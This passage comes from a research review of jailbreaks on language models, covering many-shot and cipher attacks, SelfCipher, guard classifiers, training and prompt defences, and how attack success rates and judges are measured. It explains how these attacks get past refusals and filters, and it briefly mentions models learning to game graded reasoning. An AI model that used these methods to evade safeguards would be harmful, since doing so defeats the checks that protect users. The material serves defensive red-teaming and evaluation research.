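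After further checks, three encodings remained for each guard, none of them a true cipher. The clearest result was for text with invisible characters inserted between the letters, where the guards registered harm but failed to block it in about 8% of harmful requests for one guard and 7% for the other. Zhang, Feng and colleagues treat this rate as unmeasured for true ciphers. The guards blocked at most 2% of those requests, but the probe couldn't show whether they had failed to decode the rest or had decoded them and let them through. Chat models may also behave differently from guards.

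Foreign languages are partly comparable to ciphers. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that much the same direction controls refusal in different languages, but that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones poorly in many languages other than English. A model may therefore fail to refuse in such a language because it doesn't clearly represent the prompt as harmful, even though it is able to refuse. Ciphers could cause the same failure, though a model that decodes a cipher step by step may process it quite differently from a language it has read in pretraining.

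*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned weights that models use to generate harmful content, then tested the models on 150 harmful requests in Base64. The share of answers above a set level of harmfulness fell from 20.9% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5 14B and from 17.8% to 3.1% in the 32B version. Unless the pruning also damaged their ability to use Base64, the models seem to use much the same weights for harmful answers whether or not the request is encoded. The result doesn't show whether the models detected that the requests were harmful before answering.

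Better probes alone won't settle that question. Even on plain text, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that reading only the last token, or an average over the whole sequence, wasn't enough to detect jailbreaks reliably. And a perfectly accurate probe would show that the information is present without showing whether it affects refusal.

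Researchers could learn more by intervening on a chat model that reads a cipher fluently, strengthening its harmfulness signal at the end of an encoded harmful request. If the model then refused, its refusal mechanism would evidently still work in the cipher, and the original signal was probably too weak to trigger it. If the model still complied, the problem would more likely be in the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

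## Training against the attacks, and defences outside the weights

Developers can respond to these attacks by training the model on them or by adding protections that don't change its weights. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Besides training, the defences include guards that screen the prompt, changes to the prompt itself, and guards that check the finished exchange. Any of these can make a model less useful, for example by blocking harmless requests, so a trial has to measure the loss of usefulness as well as the fall in the attack success rate (ASR).

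### Training on short many-shot attacks

Ordinary training made harmful answers less likely in the Claude 2.0 family but didn't weaken the effect of further demonstrations. Anil and colleagues therefore tried training against the attack directly. Their fine-tuning data contained prompts with one to ten demonstrations, and the target answer was always harmless. The demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, giving eight combinations. The team wanted the model to stay safe whatever the prompt contained, without losing its ability to use long prompts.

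They then tested the model with up to 30 demonstrations. SFT had raised the intercept of the power law, so harmful answers started out less likely, but had hardly changed the exponent. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations and using a reward model to penalize harmful answers. The result was much the same. Using attacks for as much as half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference.

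The effect on harmless in-context learning is harder to judge. After enough SFT, demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made a harmless answer more likely. Anil and colleagues think this is because the model had already learned what such answers look like. If so, the model lost nothing, but they didn't test whether it could still learn an unfamiliar task from its prompt, such as removing stray symbols from words.

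A developer who tested the trained model only on short attacks could easily conclude that the problem was solved. Anil and colleagues argue that a lasting remedy would have to lower the exponent or raise the floor $K$, but none of their training did either. They leave open whether a different kind of training could do so.

### Training on longer attacks and cleaning the prompt

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, which shares an author with Anil and colleagues' paper, reports a flatter curve. It combines fine-tuning with prompt cleaning. Chat models use special tags to mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's. A company that runs a model can strip these tags from user input, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used invented tags.

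The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks that ended with a suitable reply and contained 8 to 49 demonstrations for harmful requests or 8 to 65 for insults. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

The table gives the percentage of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate, out of 100 attacks in each test.

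| Test | Demonstrations | Original model | Cleaning only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 48 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 48 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 28 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Insults | 48 | 96 | 73 | 0 | 1 |

Training almost eliminated the jailbreaks, even on the second and third sets, which came from sources the model hadn't seen in training. With training and cleaning together, extra demonstrations made no difference or worked slightly against the attacker on three of the four tests.

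On the first set, harmful answers still became more likely with more demonstrations, though more slowly than before training. The researchers project that the attack would start to work again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length, but Llama 3.1's context window is up to 128,000 tokens, so the attack would fit.

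Training flattened the curve in Llama but not in Claude. The Llama researchers credit the invented tags in their training data, and say that without them the model didn't generalize beyond its training set. Prompt length could also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas the Llama tests never used more demonstrations than the longest training prompts. The curve might start to fall again beyond that length. Training Llama on short attacks with invented tags, then testing it with several hundred demonstrations, would help separate the two explanations.

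Cleaning the prompt would probably protect a stronger model less. Claude 2.0 quickly adapted to unusual speaker labels, whereas the Llama researchers suspect that their small model couldn't make sense of the invented tags.

The training did little measurable harm to the model's other abilities. The model did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples, turning strings of ones and zeros into strings of "even" and "odd". This was a fairly favourable test, since the training data also contained number puzzles. Its average score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation and instruction following, was 7.73, compared with 7.85 for the original model, a difference easily explained by chance. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful.

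The clearest drawback of the training appeared in long, harmless conversations. Two AI judges compared replies side by side and preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model gave fewer explanations and lists, and the researchers think more varied training conversations would fix this.

The researchers also tried training the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies, hoping it would learn to tell the fake assistant from the real one. This flattened the curves remarkably well. The result makes some sense, because in the Bayesian formula demonstrations lose their effect if the model treats them as text the user typed. But the researchers abandoned the method because the model might also have been learning to behave badly.

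### Safe demonstrations and warnings

Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed In-Context Defense, which puts one or two demonstrations of an assistant refusing harmful requests before the user's prompt. Their theorem also covers this defence, with $\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ in place of $\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}$. The new term is almost zero for a well-trained model, because the weight $\lambda$ of the harmful behaviour is small. With $\Delta$ at 1, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at one in a million, three safe demonstrations are enough for the defence, while an attack needs 17 harmful ones. The defence figure assumes that the prompt contains no harmful demonstrations.

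In tests on AdvBench, two safe demonstrations reduced the success rate of adversarial triggers found on other models from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama-2-Chat. They helped less against an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, whose success rate on Vicuna fell only from 59% to 48%. When the attacker searched for a trigger with the defence already in place, the average success rate on three open models fell from 65% to 40%.

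The researchers also set safe demonstrations against harmful ones on Vicuna, with these attack success rates in percent:

| Defence | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| 1 safe demonstration | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 2 safe demonstrations | 1 | 36 | 56 |

The second safe demonstration added little. If each safe demonstration cancelled a fixed amount of evidence, two of them would divide the odds of success by about the same factor in every column. The actual factors are roughly 9, 1.5 and 5. The first is unreliable because it is based on very low rates, but the other two also differ a good deal, so the theory is only a rough guide here.

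In-Context Defense has little effect on ordinary performance. With two safe demonstrations, Vicuna's score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, fell from 70.3 to 69.8, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.68 to 6.59. GPT-4's scores rose slightly. Answers took at most 2% longer. Neither benchmark is designed to measure whether a model starts refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is perhaps the most likely side effect of showing it refusals.

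Anil and colleagues tried the same defence against much longer attacks on Claude 2.0. They put 20 refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, and the attack success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. An operator could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to scale the defence to match each attack.

A written warning worked far better. The team put one paragraph before the attack, telling the model that the coming question might be a trick, and a short reminder after the final question. This cut the ASR on the 205-demonstration attack to 2% and kept it low at every length they tested, from eight demonstrations upwards.

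The paper's main text mentions only deception requests when reporting these figures, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all four harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the team's main experiment with 205 demonstrations, the ASR averaged 59% over the four categories and was 73% for deception, and the undefended ASR here is 61%.

Warnings don't always work better than demonstrations. Wei, Wang and colleagues compared their defence with a safety reminder in the system message, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Against adversarial triggers from other models, the reminder reduced Vicuna's ASR only from 60% to 39%, while two safe demonstrations reduced it to 4%. Position may matter, because Anil and colleagues' reminder came after the question, right before the model answered. Claude 2.0 may also follow written instructions better than Vicuna. Moving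 the 20 refusals to the end of the prompt would show how much of the warning's advantage came from its position.

Anil and colleagues didn't measure how their warning affected ordinary conversations. The warning says that a question may well be harmless, but it also encourages the model to suspect every user. Until someone measures how often it causes needless refusals, the 2% shows only that a prompt can block this attack, not that it would make a good default.

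### Safety training on encoded requests

If ciphers work because safety training doesn't cover them, an obvious remedy is to include encoded requests in that training. How much this would help depends partly on how well ordinary safety training already carries over to them.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested models on decrypting text in four easy ciphers, including a Caesar shift and Morse code, and counted refusing to decrypt a harmful instruction as safe behaviour. Claude decrypted 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions, so its safety training seems to have had some effect on encoded text.

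Outright refusals may not account for the whole drop. A measure of partial overlap with the correct text fell less, from 0.72 to 0.55. If Claude had refused a quarter of the requests it could otherwise decrypt perfectly, the two measures should have fallen by about the same amount. Perhaps it altered or softened some of the harmful text. Decrypting a harmful question is different from answering it, so these figures don't measure how often attacks succeed.

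In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), GPT-4o mini refused to say what tools would cut down a stop sign, but didn't refuse when the question was in Base64. Its encoded answer began with "definitely" and then became nearly nonsensical, so the encoding had also impaired the model's ability to answer. The paper also suggests that safety training on separate English and Japanese examples may still miss prompts that mix the two languages. The same problem could arise with encodings, since an attacker can combine them with each other or with demonstrations.

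Training on every encoding is impossible. There are 25 Caesar shifts of the English alphabet, but about 400 trillion trillion ways to rearrange its letters, and newer models can learn an invented alphabet from the prompt. So encoded training data would have to teach the model to judge the decoded meaning whatever the encoding. In the Llama experiments with invented tags, the researchers generated new tags at random for each prompt, and the model still resisted attacks that used them. This is somewhat encouraging, though a new tag is much easier to cope with than a new alphabet.

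The training could also teach a model to refuse anything that looks encoded, as Llama 3.1 8B already did with text in lookalike characters. If every encoded example were harmful, refusing them all would earn a perfect score, so the data would need harmless encoded requests with helpful answers. To test whether the training generalised, researchers could train on Base64 and a few Caesar shifts, then try harmful and harmless requests in Morse code and in newly invented alphabets.

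### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason from its safety rules, and it doesn't depend on showing the model more kinds of attack. The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They give it prompts together with the relevant rules, collect its reasoning and answers, and use a reward model to filter out poor examples. They then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it has to recall the rules itself. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the rules.

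OpenAI compared o1, which had this training, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests, one of jailbreaks and one of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The o1 model balanced refusing too little against refusing too much better than the others did. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar situations. For encoded prompts, its announcement gives only the ROT13 example and no success rate.

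Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that o1 scores only about 95% on OpenAI's own graph, so deliberative alignment doesn't completely solve even ordinary refusals in chat. The essay also discusses the risk that a model graded on its reasoning will learn to write whatever earns a good grade. OpenAI limits this risk by judging the reasoning only when it selects examples for fine-tuning, not during reinforcement learning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model they came from, which fits the view that training makes harmful behaviour rarer without removing it.

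Independent evidence supports training models to reason about safety. Wang and colleagues, whose refusal-trained Llama model remained vulnerable to SelfCipher, trained a model to reason from written safety guidelines before answering. They report that it resisted unfamiliar attacks better than a model that had only learned to imitate refusals. Reasoning may help a model use its knowledge of safe answers more consistently.

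Reasoning makes every answer slower and more expensive, though, and it can help an attacker by making a difficult cipher readable.

### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A guard can block a request even if the main model would comply. The simplest guards look for suspicious words or patterns, so one that looks for "bread" would miss its shifted form, "euhdg". A guard trained on plain text is also unlikely to flag the shifted word unless it can decode it. Guards tend to be smaller than the models they protect because they have to check every message with little compute, so the main model may be able to decode a cipher that the guard can't.

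Some guards use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Encoded text usually has high perplexity, so a filter can flag it without decoding it, but will also flag harmless encoded text. Perplexity filters are little use against few-shot attacks and SelfCipher, whose prompts are in ordinary language.

*Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (2025) describes a system that gives the model a summary of relevant background before it answers. In one example, a model initially answered a Base64-encoded question about how a hacker might exploit weak cryptography. Once it had the summary, it recognized the encoding and refused. This shows that extra context can change the outcome, but the original answer only listed attack types found in any textbook, so the refusal could equally count as a mistake.

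In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test. They assumed that developers can't anticipate every jailbreak and asked how quickly a guard could adapt to a new one. They took one successful example of each of six attacks, including many-shot and cipher attacks, and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on it. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta, on these variations and ordinary user messages, and used it to screen prompts for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

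With one example of each attack, the fine-tuned guard cut the average ASR by 99.6% for attacks of the kind it had seen and by 93.6% for new variants. These are relative reductions, so a 93.6% cut would take an ASR of 50% to about 3%. The guard trained on cipher attacks that used a Caesar shift or ASCII, and the new variant used Morse code. For the many-shot attack, the new variant had more demonstrations. Without the generated variations, the average ASR across familiar and new attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all of them.

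Filters made of fixed text patterns also did well on familiar attacks but lost more of their effect on new variants, as we would expect of a defence that matches only surface text. It is unclear whether the fine-tuned guard had learned to decode Morse code or simply to block text that looks encoded. Refusals of ordinary messages rose only slightly, but the researchers measured them on general ChatGPT conversations. These probably included few encoded messages, so a guard that blocked all Morse code could have produced the same result.

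The headline figures also average over all six attacks and the three models, so they don't show how well the guard did against ciphers or many-shot attacks specifically. The many-shot attack never worked on GPT-4o, so the team left that combination out. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who knew about the system might design attacks around it, and that a quick response does little good if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

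Their guard checked only the prompt, because checking answers can delay a reply that users expect to see word by word. Other guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, can check the request and the answer together. This should help most against few-shot attacks and SelfCipher, since the harmful answer is in plain language. With a true cipher, the answer is encoded too. A guard that also has the prompt can use any explanation of the cipher there, but it must still be able to apply the cipher.

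### What this means for models in use in 2026

These trials measured attack success rates on models released in 2023 and 2024, so we can't infer from them how often the attacks work on the leading products of late 2026. In more recent results, basic many-shot attacks mostly failed on several leading models from 2024 and 2025, but invented ciphers still worked in Rivasseau's 2026 tests of frontier models with reasoning turned off.

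A commercial service may also have guards that tests of the model alone don't include, and its operator can retrain those guards as soon as a new attack appears. The same model can therefore be easier or harder to jailbreak depending on when and where someone tests it.

When a model's weights are published, training is the only one of these defences included in them. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the guards, warnings and prompt cleaning. They can also undo the safety training with further fine-tuning, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* acknowledges, and would then not need a jailbreak.

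## Comparing attack success rates across tasks and studies

If one study reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 70% and another reports 20%, the tests may differ more than the attacks or the models do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison is fair only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately. For example, a medical trial that compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would be comparing different quantities, and adding more patients wouldn't fix that.

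### What has to match

The choice of requests can change which model looks safer. When Yuan and colleagues encoded Chinese requests in Unicode, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to 26.6% of requests about crimes, compared with 10.7% for GPT-4. Averaged over all the domains, the order reversed, with 17.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45.2% for GPT-4.

Some collections include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of them. Some collections also include many requests for the same thing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, so a weakness on that subject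 counts 24 times.

The denominator matters most when many answers are invalid. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used two judges to classify Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests in Swahili. GPT-4o labelled 129 answers unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid, so the ASR was 41% among all answers but 59% among valid ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 133 unsafe, 111 safe and 71 invalid, giving 42% and 55%. The judges found similar numbers of unsafe answers but disagreed more about how many were invalid, so the choice of judge changed the rate among valid answers more than the rate among all answers.

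Yuan and colleagues calculated attack success rates as a share of all answers, valid or not. They gave no rate for ciphers that hardly ever produced a valid answer, so an average of their published figures would overstate how well ciphers work in general.

A system prompt can change refusal rates as much as training can. *The Jailbreak Tax* used one to tell Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of school maths problems with the system prompt, compared with 95.5% after supervised fine-tuning on refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model refused only 69.5% with the system prompt. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different attack success rates because one left out the developer's default system prompt.

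Success rates also depend on the model's version. Yuan and colleagues chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because other researchers had found it safer, so a paper that names only "GPT-4" omits information needed to compare its results. The judge's version matters too. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained an open judge and warned that a company can change a commercial one without notice.

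They also found that the maximum answer length can change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge looks for keywords, perhaps because a longer answer has more room for a phrase that sounds like a refusal. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

### GPT-4 under three tests

The table shows attack success rates for GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The Crimes results come from Yuan and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge. The other results come from Wei, Wang and colleagues, who used HarmBench's judge for both collections but added a keyword search and human checks for AdvBench.

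| Prompt | Crimes | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 3 demonstrations | 1.0% | – | – |
| 5 demonstrations | – | 1% | 12% |
| 20 demonstrations | – | 81% | 65% |
| SelfCipher with 3 demonstrations | 70.9% | – | – |

Figures in the same column are comparable. In the Crimes column, the requests, judge and temperature stayed the same, so adding the SelfCipher instructions to the three demonstrations explains the rise from 1.0% to 70.9%. Increasing the demonstrations from five to 20 explains the rise from 1% to 81% on AdvBench and from 12% to 65% on HarmBench.

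Comparisons between columns are misleading. With five demonstrations, GPT-4's attack success rate is 12 times as high on HarmBench as on AdvBench, but the demonstrations raised each rate by only one percentage point, so the gap was already there without the attack. It may come from the judging or from the requests. Some requests include background material, and Mazeika and colleagues found that models complied with those considerably more often.

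Subtracting the starting rate doesn't fully solve the problem. The rise is 54 points on HarmBench and 81 on AdvBench, but the demonstrations came from AdvBench. The table also doesn't show whether SelfCipher, at 70.9%, is a weaker attack than 20 plain demonstrations. To find out, researchers would have to run both on the same requests with the same judge.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

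An ASR usually counts requests rather than attempts, so a request can count as a success after one try or after hundreds. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an ASR of 89% for varying a model's sampling settings and 31% for an automated search for adversarial triggers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined this comparison and noted that the 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% came from a single answer. An attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

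The same thing happens when researchers try many ciphers. Suppose they try 21 on each request, and each cipher works 10% of the time. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one works is

$$
1-(1-0.1)^{21}\approx 0.89
$$

An "any cipher" rate of 89% can therefore come from 21 ciphers that each work only 10% of the time, if their results are independent. Real results are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. If all 21 ciphers worked only on the same tenth of the requests, the "any cipher" rate would be 10%. If each cipher had a 20% chance of working on requests in the same half of the set and no chance on the rest, the rate would be about 50%.

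Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The best single jailbreak averaged 0.74, but choosing the best one for each request raised the average to 0.95. The higher figure is a reasonable measure of the risk from someone with time to try them all, but it isn't the success rate of any one attack.

Sampling settings matter more as the number of attempts grows. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Llama 2 experiment with 49 different settings, the ASR for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The ASR for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. If a request's chance of success rises from zero to 5%, the single-answer rate hardly changes, but the request now has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

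Repeating a plain request can work about as well as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2 and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 31% with a single attempt, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may mean nothing.

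An attack that sometimes works can also fail in every trial if the sample is small. If an attack works 6% of the time, the probability that it fails in all of 50 independent trials is $0.94^{50}$, or about 4.5%. By the usual 5% standard, zero successes in 50 trials is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests could give almost 60,000 harmful answers.

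Larger tests are still fairly imprecise. Souly and colleagues calculate that, using their 313 requests, a test can measure an average score to within about 0.046 with 90% confidence in the worst case. A test of that size could easily miss a 2.5-point difference like the one between Su and colleagues' SFT and DPO models on HarmBench.

### What judges count as a success

The simplest judges search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count every other answer as a success. They work badly with ciphers. A Caesar shift of three turns "I cannot" into "L fdqqrw", so they will count the refusal as a success unless it is decoded first. Even after decoding, one wrong letter in the phrase can make them miss the refusal.

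HarmBench's judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. It counts an attack as successful if the model does what the user asked or clearly tries to, so code can count even if it doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its ability. They also checked that the judge could handle unrelated text and answers that begin with a refusal but then comply.

StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, gives each answer a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict:

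$$
\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}
$$

The judge sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the benchmark converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets 0.25 and 0.75, for a score of 0.5.

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse questions about baking bread. The table shows how each set of criteria would probably apply to the model's answers after an attack.

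| Answer | Keyword judge | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannpt help with that." | Success | Failure | 0 |
| "Flor zzq ovn ovn brd." | Success | Failure | About 0 |
| "Mix the ingredients and bake until done." | Success | Probably success | Low |
| A detailed recipe that bakes the dough at 20 °C | Success | Success | High, unless the judge notices the error |
| A detailed recipe that works | Success | Success | Near 1 |

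Cipher attacks often produce garbled, vague or incorrect answers, so their success rates depend more on the scoring criteria than those of plain-language few-shot attacks do. HarmBench's rule suits studies of whether a model still refuses, and StrongREJECT's score is closer to how much help an attacker gets, though neither reliably detects confident answers that are wrong.

JailbreakBench, a benchmark from 2024, goes further than HarmBench in standardizing test conditions, including how much access the attacker has to the model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even complete standardization wouldn't be enough to make success rates comparable, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

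### How often judges are wrong

Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 answers. A keyword judge overestimated their harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT's main judge were each off by about 0.01 on average. The keyword judge also tended to rank the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for HarmBench's judge and 0.85 for StrongREJECT's.

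In *PandaGuard* (2025), a keyword judge agreed with model judges only slightly more often than expected by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.07 and 0.13.

Model judges also have weaknesses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newly released judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on the same models.

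The effect of such errors follows from a simple formula:

$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on one model, that model's measured ASR is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% on the other, its measured ASR is 60%.

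Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and researchers try 21 ciphers on each request, about 35% of requests will have at least one false success, assuming the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 small variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest after.

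That study used 6,642 human labels and found that judges were, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. They may be more accurate on ordinary answers, because the researchers labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals that judges classify easily. People considered only 1,437 (22%) of these answers harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The correction ignores harmful answers that the first judge missed, so it can only lower an ASR.

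Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes they all agreed on the wrong label. The safest check is to have people label a random sample of all answers for each model and attack, including those the judge marked as safe.

Testing every request with and without the attack also helps. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* with eight open-weight models, 264 requests and 11 attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them, a 7.57-point difference they call the resilience gap.

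The judges in that benchmark tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. If their error rates were the same with and without the attacks, the formula implies that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The true gap would then be larger than 7.57 points, even though both measured rates might be too high. This reasoning fails if an attack changes the judges' error rates, which could easily happen when it garbles the answers.

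Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust, but Maple and colleagues suggest that they may have failed to understand the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Testing the models on harmless requests in the same format would help distinguish these explanations.

### When a successful answer is a bad one

Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported ASR of 43% for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's answers were mostly empty or incoherent. To see whether jailbreaks make models less capable, they tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model modified to remove its safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Refusals should have had little effect on either test. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers in both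 tests.

*The Jailbreak Tax* also reworded school maths problems to sound dangerous, for example by asking for the sum of two bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse. For comparison, it used problems about unicorns and magic potions to test how well the model handled unusual wording. Jailbreaks got Claude to answer the dangerous-sounding versions, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

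The accuracy loss varied widely between attacks and had no clear relation to how often they succeeded. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request reduced accuracy on school maths by up to 92%. Many-shot attacks largely preserved accuracy but succeeded less than 20% of the time on biology questions in one test. Ranking attacks by ASR can therefore give quite different results from ranking them by how useful the answers are.

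Studies disagree on whether stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. *The Jailbreak Tax* found that most attacks caused similar losses in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, while Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses in stronger Claude models. The results may differ because the attacks did. Zhu and colleagues mostly used ciphers, which stronger models decode better, whereas an attack that rewrites a question may change its meaning, and a stronger model can't recover the lost information.

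Multiple-choice tests may understate how much jailbreaks reduce performance on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost an average of 40% of its performance on an agentic task.

### A standard for comparing base, SFT and preference-tuned models

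A good comparison would use a base model, an SFT model trained from it, and several runs each of preference tuning and of further SFT, all starting from that SFT model. Every model should answer the same requests under the same conditions:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | The starting rate |
| 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 unsafe demonstrations | The few-shot attack |
| The same numbers of harmless demonstrations | The effect of a longer prompt |
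| Each cipher with harmless demonstrations | The encoding without unsafe examples |
| Each cipher with unsafe demonstrations | The full cipher attack |
| SelfCipher with unsafe demonstrations | Talk of a cipher without an encoding |
| SelfCipher with "English" in place of "Cipher Code" | The same instructions without the cipher |

Testing about 400 harmful requests would give a single attack success rate a margin of error of at most five percentage points at 95% confidence. Comparing the models request by request would usually be more precise than comparing their overall rates. Researchers should use several sets of demonstrations, drawn from a different source than the requests.

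The base model has never learned the chat format, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. It could then look safe only because it didn't answer. Researchers should therefore test all the models in the same plain question-and-answer layout with no system prompt, then test the tuned models again in their usual chat format.

For each request and condition, the models could write ten answers at temperature 1, all with the same length limit. The main result should be the average success rate of a single attempt. Researchers can separately report the share of requests with at least one success in ten attempts, and any rate that combines several ciphers.

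Once the answers are decoded, the judge should sort them into refusals, invalid answers, harmless answers and harmful answers. Reporting all four counts lets readers calculate the ASR as a share of all answers or of valid answers only. A separate quality score, like StrongREJECT's, would show how useful the harmful answers are. Asking each model harmless questions with known answers, in the same ciphers and with the same prompts, would show whether it can use the encoding and whether it refuses everything encoded.

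Judge errors are a particular risk here because preference tuning changes a model's style as well as its refusals, and style affects judges. People should label a random sample of answers from each model in each condition without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers can then estimate the TPR and FPR and correct the measured rate:

$$
\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}
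$$

In the example of two equally safe models, the correction turns both 46% and 60% back into 50%. It becomes unreliable when the TPR and FPR are close, as they are for a judge that performs little better than chance. In that case, researchers need a better judge or more human labels.

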